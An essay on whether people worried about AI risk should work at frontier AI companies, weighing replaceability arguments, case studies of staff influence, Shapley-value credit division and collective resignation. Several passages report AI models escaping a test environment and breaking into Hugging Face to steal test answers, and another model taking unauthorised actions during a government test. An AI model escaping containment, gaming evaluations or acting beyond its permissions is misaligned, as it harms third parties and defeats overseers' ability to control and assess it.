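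Remmelt Ellen, who had complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, goes further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (February 2024). Ellen argues that safety researchers can't keep up while their colleagues make AI systems ever more complex and connect them to more of the world. Research on dangerous abilities may even give those colleagues ideas. Managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to product work, and the researchers must comply or lose their jobs. Ellen adds that the appearance of caution helps the company attract idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to the public.

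If this is right, the credibility term could be the largest in the sum. People who believe a company has the danger under control will see less need to restrain it, so a safety team that achieves little could do harm by appearing effective.

Derek Shiller, a commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen said it depended on the work, and that staff who narrowed an AI system's purpose would be doing good. But if a safety job was close to ceremonial, Ellen would prefer that the company leave it unfilled and admit it was scaling up recklessly.

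Shiller didn't think it was at all obvious that the work was ceremonial. He also saw some value even in ceremonial jobs, because capabilities researchers would probably take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch with a worried colleague every day, and because employees can leave a record of their objections. Ellen replied that whistleblowing was the crux, and that having safety researchers inside might turn out well after all if they were willing to expose malpractice.

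Hilton answered Ellen on behalf of 80,000 Hours, which disagreed that safety research at these companies was harmful overall. Hilton said that even a non-safety role there could be the best step for some readers. That August, the charity advised readers to avoid most non-safety roles at these companies.

Rogero and Ellen both expect the job to change the person. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey shared this fear. One had noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity were significant causes. Another could imagine somebody joining to learn about AI, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the risk was overblown without hearing a good argument for that view.

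These are impressions, and there is another explanation. People who already think alignment is easy have less reason to avoid these companies, and those who become more worried may leave, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Either way, a new safety-minded employee will work with people who are less worried than they are.

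### How much would a tiny improvement be worth?

A reader who disagreed with Rogero thought his argument fails if these companies have even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, because raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another reader replied by assuming that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. On that assumption, joining a company does net harm if it speeds AI up enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by just 0.0025 percentage points.

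That figure is correct if either group's success would be enough and their chances are independent. The extra 0.01 points for the companies help only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. A loss of 0.0025 points for the nonprofits matters only in the 80% of cases where the companies fail, so it cancels that gain.

The first reader found such probabilities unrealistic, and 80% seems very generous to the nonprofits. If both groups have a 20% chance, joining does net harm only if the nonprofits lose at least 0.01 points as a result. The example still shows that even a real improvement at one company can make the world less safe if it slightly reduces the time everyone else has.

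The calculation also assumes that a company would use a solution found elsewhere. Another of Rogero's readers asked how AI would ever be aligned if the companies building it had no alignment researchers. Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably follow a flawless manual written by outsiders. Perhaps they could, but outsiders are more likely to produce partial and disputed results, and somebody inside has to understand those well enough to apply them. That is a good reason to want at least a few alignment researchers at every company.

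### One in 6,000

The anonymous respondent who defended capabilities jobs argued that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field. The harm this does depends on how much a small loss of time matters.

Suppose that the field would take ten years to build dangerous AI, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. One more researcher then brings the date forward by about 15 hours. Suppose also that every extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 15 hours then adds about a 1 in 60,000 chance of catastrophe, or more than 130,000 deaths in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

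In the earlier worked example, one more person in an alignment field of 1,000 lowered the risk by about 1 in 70,000. On these invented figures, an average capabilities researcher adds slightly more risk than an average alignment researcher removes.

The respondent, who thought a small speed-up reduced safety only slightly, would object to the second assumption. If a year makes a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point, the harm falls to 1 in 600,000. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how much a year matters as on the number of researchers.

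Another respondent thought that time was scarce. An alignment problem might take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. If humanity would survive for only five years after inventing AGI, researchers could solve half the problem in that time, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If the work has to happen in sequence, hiring more people can't make up for lost time.

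The respondent divides the harm among 6,000 people but compares each person's share with what one person might achieve later, perhaps as the leader of a new area of AI safety. Most people who take such a job won't become leaders, so the benefit has to be divided among recruits too. Suppose that a leader would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, that one recruit in 50 becomes a leader, and that half of those would have become leaders anyway. The expected benefit per recruit is then 1 in 100,000, which is smaller than the harm of 1 in 60,000. If one recruit in 20 became a leader, the benefit would be larger than the harm.

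The size of the field is another weak point, because anybody can make their share look smaller by choosing a larger group. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, estimated that there were plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers. On that count, a new capabilities researcher adds 1/100,000 to the field. But most of those 100,000 did not work at frontier AI companies, and one of the survey's respondents thought that most academic research did little to bring AGI closer. Todd's estimate of fewer than 10,000 people doing frontier AI research is a better denominator for someone about to join them.

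Even among those people, some matter far more than others. A respondent who opposed capabilities work said that top researchers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Competition for such researchers suggests that companies also think some individuals move the field by more than 15 hours.

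Few applicants are in that class, but a small chance of an exceptional contribution can dominate the average. One respondent was open to capabilities jobs but said it would probably be wrong to give an employer a brilliant idea that would bring AGI forward by six months. Six months is about 300 times as long as 15 hours. If one recruit in 300 had such an idea and shared it, the average speedup per recruit would double from 15 hours to about 30.

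The 1/6,000 argument is therefore more reassuring for a junior engineer who would do routine work for a year or two than for an outstanding researcher. Outstanding researchers could also do more than most for safety, so their choice of work matters more.

### "Someone less worried would take the job"

One reader of Ellen's post thought it was probably good for worried people to take even capabilities jobs. The reader argued that somebody else would do the work about as well, so a worried hire would barely speed up the company and would bring concerns the other person lacked. Managers might also listen more closely to a worried engineer than to safety staff, who are expected to raise concerns as part of their job.

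This argument works only if the company would almost certainly have hired someone else whose work would add nearly as much risk as yours. Suppose your work would add 10 units of risk, the runner-up's would add 9.5, and your influence would remove 1. If the company would certainly have hired the runner-up, your work adds only half a unit, and you reduce risk by half a unit overall. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the company would have left the post empty, your work adds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 units on average, more than twice what your influence removes.

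Besides the shortage of talent at these companies, 80,000 Hours gives another reason to expect whoever they hired instead of you to be less good at the job. Companies don't always choose the best applicant, but an offer is still evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful.

The same two points are reasons to accept a safety role. You would probably reduce the risk more than the runner-up would, and the company might otherwise leave the work undone.

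## What have safety-minded employees changed from inside?

Several years of events now bear on Wiblin's claim that pressure from staff works. They are hard to interpret, because a company that does what its staff asked might have done it anyway. The best clues are the order of events and the reasons leaders gave for their decisions.

### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which covers cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write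 their own.

Safety staff worked on these documents, so they clearly influenced the contents, but it is less clear why the idea spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly credits recruits for such changes. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety-minded people can influence companies whose offers they decline.

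But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, worries that applicants may cite such a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Others were also pushing for frameworks. The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably helped, but nobody has shown that OpenAI and Google would not have written frameworks without it.

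A published framework at least gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI didn't confirm that the incident had crossed that threshold.

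Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, which had been a reason some employees joined. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so they can drop a particular promise more easily than they can stop publishing a framework altogether.

### The superalignment team

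OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a cofounder, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years, but never came close to providing that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power.

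When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman that November, many employees wanted him back, as The Decoder notes, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats when he returned. The threat was probably the staff's most effective use of their power, and they used it against the directors most worried about safety.

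Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team the same month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues felt discouraged from publishing research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

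About two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its first members. The timing suggests that the resignations influenced the decision, though this is an inference. OpenAI didn't re-form the superalignment team. Aleksander Mądry, who ran the Preparedness team, lost that job in July 2024, and his successor had stepped down by the following April. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team too, which OpenAI denies.

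Safety leaders at OpenAI therefore had enough influence to get a team and a public promise of resources, but not enough to make the company keep that promise. Some of them then left. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, who stayed for about six months. Sutskever founded his own company. Their departure was a bigger loss to OpenAI than to AI safety as a whole.

### The exit agreements

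Departing employees had more success in changing OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within days, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI removed the terms, told former employees that it wouldn't take back their equity, and released most of them from their promises.

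The link is about as clear here as it ever gets, because OpenAI had used these agreements for years and dropped them within a week of the report, and its chief executive apologised for them. But the change came from former employees and a journalist, and OpenAI gave up little besides control over its critics.

In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a broader version of the same change. They wanted companies not to make any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism", The Hill reported. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they worried about were still legal. Two years later, according to Wiblin, Google was introducing clauses that restricted what its staff could say.

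### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

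By the first evening, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. One of the signers put the total at 1,386 that autumn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints a comparison with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
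|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | About 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, but this is weak evidence of staff influence because the signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. The executives were asking the government for something they already wanted, and the request committed them to nothing in the meantime. Even with executives among the signers, nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names, perhaps because they feared that signing would count against them.

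Both companies also paused some training that summer, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Some people in the industry credited the letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The letter can hardly have caused OpenAI's pause, because Altman had already talked about the pause in an interview, and thezvi was referring to his remarks the day after the letter came out. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic paused after two incidents of its own, in one of which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. It mentioned the letter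 when it announced the pause, but only in connection with future coordination.

The letter may still have made the pauses longer, or made the companies more willing to announce them. It also put rival companies' employees on one public list, which made it easier for them to speak up later. The government the signers had appealed to was less receptive. By mid-September President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

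### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and other dangers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he felt he couldn't act with enough integrity at the company. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) recounts that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a similarly public way within a week. There is no sign that Anthropic changed anything in response to Sharma, and that same month it gave up its unilateral commitments to pause.

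Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and his post had more than 170 million views within about a week. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which is capabilities work rather than safety work. *Meet Jacob Coxon*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned and left two months before his shares were due to vest.

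Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be careful. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is the replaceability argument again, and Coxon was asking people whose work might harm everyone to stop relying on it.

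Coxon got unusual support from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of public rebuke until then.

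Within days, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed it within 48 hours. Coxon probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had said that month that the world might have to pace AI development. About a week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had also announced that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute to pacing. Amodei doesn't mention Coxon in the essay. He says the speed of AI progress since the middle of the year and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him.

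Coxon's effect on the public is much better documented. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and politicians and celebrities talked about his resignation. This probably made it harder for Amodei's rivals to ignore the essay, and may have affected when it came out. But Understanding AI didn't expect anyone to force the companies to change how they worked in the following months. The House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and the United States and China didn't seem close to a deal.

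Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting in outside evaluators was the only step in the essay that Anthropic could take without its competitors or a government. Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, access to staff and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic later signed such an agreement with METR, although it told employees not to share the designs of its models. METR's researchers then reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic would have had good reason to keep that finding private if it had wanted only flattering evaluations.

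### The researchers OpenAI fired

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack helped prompt Coxon's resignation. He called its report a "holy s—" moment, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account. METR's report depended partly on people inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, was METR's main technical contact and says he warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

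His colleague Mikita Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans couldn't read. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. In August Balesni and others wrote a proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. With OpenAI's permission, he says, he also discussed it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar plan.

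In early October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, who had signed the July letter. The company had been looking for the source of a news story about the design of its latest model. Investigators had asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt.

The three say the company gave them no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says it told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking anything. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies being the source of the story.

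OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They didn't say what the breach was. They said the decisions weren't about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

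Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence that might settle it is confidential. OpenAI's record doesn't help its case. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

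After they were fired, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers talk freely with the rest of the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI later announced a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share. On monitoring, OpenAI agreed that the industry needs a commitment but did not make one.

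Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the firings show a weakness in the plan of working from inside. Korbak and Balesni got much of their influence by working with outsiders, who could publish findings or bring rival companies to an agreement. That work requires sharing information, and the company decides afterwards whether an employee shared too much. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. If so, OpenAI may have lost some of the work of employees who stayed, as well as that of the three it fired.

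### The delay at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, or later if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Of the steps companies took in 2026, this comes closest to what worried staff had been asking for.

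It also came 12 days after the Center for AI Safety released a statement, on 18 November, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the centre counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

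But the statement can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its models better against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, highlights this passage and adds that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. The statement may still have influenced how prominently Amodei announced the delay.

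Staff may have influenced the decision itself, since hundreds had signed the July letter and some had publicly agreed with Coxon. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping thieves from copying its models, and nobody has shown which mattered more. Investors don't seem to have minded, as the share price rose by almost 16% that day.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other companies don't have to wait, which helps explain the gap between the two figures.

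### Cases nobody hears about

This record leaves out most of what happens inside the companies. A researcher who objects to a release and loses the argument usually says nothing in public, because they signed a confidentiality agreement or want to try again next time, while the company has an incentive to publicise the times it was careful. Balesni's proposal might have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't fired him. Some successes must be hidden too, such as when someone talks a manager out of a dangerous experiment. But companies decide much of what the public learns, so the known cases probably make inside influence look stronger than it is.

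Public resignations have the opposite problem, because Coxon's is so well remembered that it can make leaving seem more effective than staying. Leaving has sometimes worked better, most clearly over the exit agreements. But William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in it to make responsible decisions about AGI, and neither he nor Sharma drew nearly as much attention as Coxon. Someone who resigns in protest is more likely to get a response like theirs.

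Coxon's warning also owed a lot to people who hadn't left. Korbak had helped METR investigate the attack, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of what Coxon wrote while they still worked at Anthropic. Without them, the company could more easily have dismissed him as a disillusioned former employee, so they should get some of the credit for what he achieved by leaving.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without their safety-minded employees, and comparing companies is a poor substitute. thezvi noticed that xAI was missing from the July letter, yet the head of SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay as quickly as the others did. An executive can evidently support pacing in public without much visible pressure from staff. Anthropic had the largest share of signers, and it let evaluators in and delayed a model, but it also dropped its commitments to pause and doubled its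 speed. Its staff may have made it more careful. It may also have attracted careful people because its founders already cared about safety, and a comparison with xAI can't separate these effects.

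## Does marginal reasoning still work when many people follow the same advice?

Someone reasoning at the margin works out what they would change if everybody else carried on as before. That assumption is reasonable for one person making a private decision, but less reasonable for a charity that gives the same answer to hundreds of thousands of readers, because if enough of them follow the advice, they change the numbers it was based on.

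Suppose a field needs one more worker, who would do 100 units of good, and an adviser tells 1,000 readers about the gap. Each reader who moves into the field must retrain, and gives up 1 unit of good they would have done in their old job during that time. Each reader, considering only their own move, correctly expects it to do 99 units more good than staying. If all 1,000 move, one fills the gap and the other 999 retrain for nothing, so together they do 900 units less good than if they had all stayed in their old jobs.

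If the readers couldn't talk to each other, their best strategy would be for each to move with a probability of about 1 in 217. Four or five would then move on average, somebody would almost certainly fill the gap, and the expected gain would be about 94 units. People don't choose careers at random, but most readers ignore most advice, which has a similar effect, so an adviser who wants the right number of people to move has to guess how many will listen.

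Most fields fill up more gradually. With ordinary diminishing returns, newcomers keep helping, but a different problem may become the better choice before they have all arrived. Suppose one more person adds 3,000/n units of good in AI safety and 1,000/n in pandemic prevention, where n is the number of people already in that field. With 1,000 people in AI safety and 500 in pandemic prevention, the next person adds 3 units in AI safety and 2 in pandemic prevention, so the adviser ranks AI safety first. That ranking is right for the first 500 readers who act on it. AI safety then has 1,500 people, and the next person would add 2 units in either field. After that, readers should split three to one between AI safety and pandemic prevention, so of 1,000 readers, 875 should go into AI safety and 125 into pandemic prevention. If all 1,000 go into AI safety, the last of them adds only 1.5 units, instead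 of the 2 they could have added in pandemic prevention.

An adviser could prevent overcrowding by publishing a target number of people for each problem along with its rank. Frequent updates to the ranking also help, but only partly, because training takes years and the field may fill up before a student finishes.

Effective Altruism Concepts describes a charity that can use exactly $5,000, and a donor who knows that someone else is considering giving it the same amount. If both give, half the money is wasted, but if each leaves it to the other, the charity gets nothing.

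In 2016, 80,000 Hours said in *The value of coordination* that comparing the world with and without your action had worked pretty well in the early days of effective altruism, but started to break down in a community of thousands who change their plans in response to each other.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose an adviser persuades a student to try AI safety, a funder pays for the training, and the student completes it. If any of the three had not done their part, the career change wouldn't have happened. Each can therefore truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of one career change, so together they can claim three, though only one happened. 80,000 Hours and MATS may be double counting in this way when both count the same person.

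The three claims don't contradict each other, because each compares the world with a different alternative. But donors can overpay when they fund each claim separately. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a 2018 article on coordination, gives a hypothetical example in which GiveWell researches charities and another group, The Life You Can Save, promotes the research. Together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each spends $6 and tells its donors that it raised $10, so each looks worth funding, but the donors have paid $12 in total to raise $10.

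Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposed dividing the credit with a formula from game theory, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The formula treats the participants as if they arrived one at a time, credits each with whatever their arrival adds to the total, and averages the results over every possible order of arrival. The adviser, the funder and the trainee can arrive in six orders. The career change requires all three, so whoever arrives last gets all the credit. Each of them arrives last in two of the six orders, and therefore gets a third of the credit.

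In general, if v(S) is the good that a group S would do by itself, and there are n participants, the share of participant i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every possible group S of the other participants, where |S| is the number of people in the group. For the trainee, only the group with both the adviser and the funder adds to the sum, because the trainee contributes nothing to a smaller group. That gives 2! × 0!/3!, or one third.

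Shapley values divide credit into shares that always add up to the total, so the same good is never counted twice. Interchangeable participants get equal shares, and somebody who never adds anything gets nothing. These properties also prevent the opposite error, in which nobody gets any credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either would have done so without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact. Shapley values give them half the credit each.

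If a second adviser would also have persuaded the same trainee, neither adviser made any difference on the counterfactual view, while the funder and the trainee can each still claim a whole career change. Shapley values give each adviser 1/12 of the credit and the funder and the trainee 5/12 each, so an adviser who could easily have been replaced still gets some credit, though less than one who couldn't.

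Sempere applies this to hiring. A job is worth 100 units, and any of seven equally good applicants, who would otherwise be idle, could do it. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero because another could take the job. The organisation's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six applicants.) Most of the credit therefore goes to the organisation for creating the job. This fits the shortage of jobs in AI safety better than the shortage of applicants.

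He also considers a harmful case, in which ten people release copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so on the counterfactual view nobody did any harm. Shapley values instead divide the damage equally among the ten. This is a way to quantify the objection to "someone else would take the job", though it is clearer about who is to blame than about what any of them should do next.

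### When the two methods disagree

In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can either jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10 units.

| Plan | Total good | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund the joint project | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Each funds a separate project | 20 | 10 | 10 |

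If they choose the plan with the higher counterfactual impact, they fund the joint project and do 15 units of good. If they choose the one with the higher Shapley value, they fund separate projects and do 20. The same could happen if two researchers each chose a project that can't succeed without them over smaller projects that would achieve more in total.

One reader replied that the example works only while both donors are still deciding. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can complete it and gain 15 units, or fund something else and gain 10. She should complete it, but under a simple use of the Shapley value she would get credit for only 7.5 of the 15 units, and so would choose the separate project. The reader suggested counting only people whose decisions are still open and treating everyone else as part of the circumstances. Another reader answered that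 Shapley values should always be calculated this way. Once Bob's choice is settled, Alice is the only participant left, so her Shapley value equals her marginal impact.

They still disagreed about how often other people's choices are settled. A third reader pointed out that large funders watch each other and adjust their giving from year to year, so money that looks committed now may go elsewhere later.

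The Shapley value can also give bad advice. In an example from a related discussion, you can give $5,000 to one of two projects. The first would save three lives, and another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it if you don't. The second would save one life and has no other donor. The Shapley value splits the credit for the first project between you and the other donor, so you would get credit for one and a half lives by funding it and only one by funding the second. But funding the second project would almost certainly result in four lives saved overall, rather than three. Someone who used the Shapley value to choose between a popular job and one that would otherwise stay unfilled could make the same mistake.

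So neither score is safe to maximise, and people who can predict how others will respond should compare the totals directly. An adviser writing for thousands of readers influences all their choices at once and should consider what they would do together. A reader who must answer a job offer by Friday can treat most other people's choices as settled, and ordinary counterfactual reasoning works well for them.

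Shapley values also depend on whether a group counts as one participant or several. If 80,000 Hours' podcast and advising team were both necessary for the career change and counted separately, there would be four participants, and 80,000 Hours would get half the credit instead of a third. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people are cooperating, but the formula doesn't determine whether to count the two teams separately.

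80,000 Hours had not yet evaluated whether Shapley values have the right properties. It advises donors who risk paying twice to treat all the groups involved as one organisation, compare their total costs with their total results, and then divide the money by judgement. It also says it usually claims only to have brought a career change forward by one to three years, so others can take some of the credit.

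### When nothing happens until enough people join

When returns diminish, a crowd achieves less than its members expect from their separate calculations. A strike, a boycott or a mass resignation can achieve more than such calculations suggest, because it may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size.

Suppose 100 engineers at a frontier AI company could stop a dangerous training run, which would do 1,000 units of good, but only if at least 50 of them threatened to resign. If you are one of the 100, your threat matters only if exactly 49 of the others make it too. With fewer, the protest fails even if you join, and with more, it succeeds without you. If the other 99 decide independently, your chance of tipping the balance is:

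| Chance that each colleague joins | Chance that you make the difference |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 46,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 77 |
| 50% | 1 in 13 |
| 70% | 1 in 107,000 |

Suppose stopping the training run does 1,000 units of good, but making the threat reduces the good you do by 5 units, perhaps because the company may push you out of useful work. Joining is worthwhile if your chance of making the difference is better than 1 in 200. It is if you expect 40% or 50% of your colleagues to join, but not if you expect 30%. If all 100 engineers expect only 30% to join, nobody joins and the training run goes ahead, although by acting together they would have gained 1,000 units and lost 500.

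Nobody knows the odds this precisely, and uncertainty often strengthens the case for joining. If you think any number of colleagues from 0 to 99 is equally likely to join, your chance of making the difference is 1 in 100. Your expected effect is then 10 units, twice the cost. (This is also your Shapley share of the 1,000 units, because averaging over every order of arrival amounts to the same assumption.)

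The engineers can do better still by making their threats conditional. Each could promise to resign only if 49 others do, so they would lose much less if the attempt failed. But they also need to know about each other's promises, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, when a group can improve things only by switching all at once, each person has to know that the others will switch too. OpenAI's staff coordinated this way when they threatened to leave together unless Sam Altman came back. The open letter of July 2026 let employees see who shared their worries, but not how many would resign over them.

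People who are refusing job offers are harder to organise because they mostly don't know each other. If a project needs 20 specialists and only 30 people in the world are qualified, it can still go ahead after ten refusals but not after eleven. Fewer than eleven refusals may make things worse, because the people most worried about safety are the most likely to refuse, and the company then fills its posts with people who worry less.

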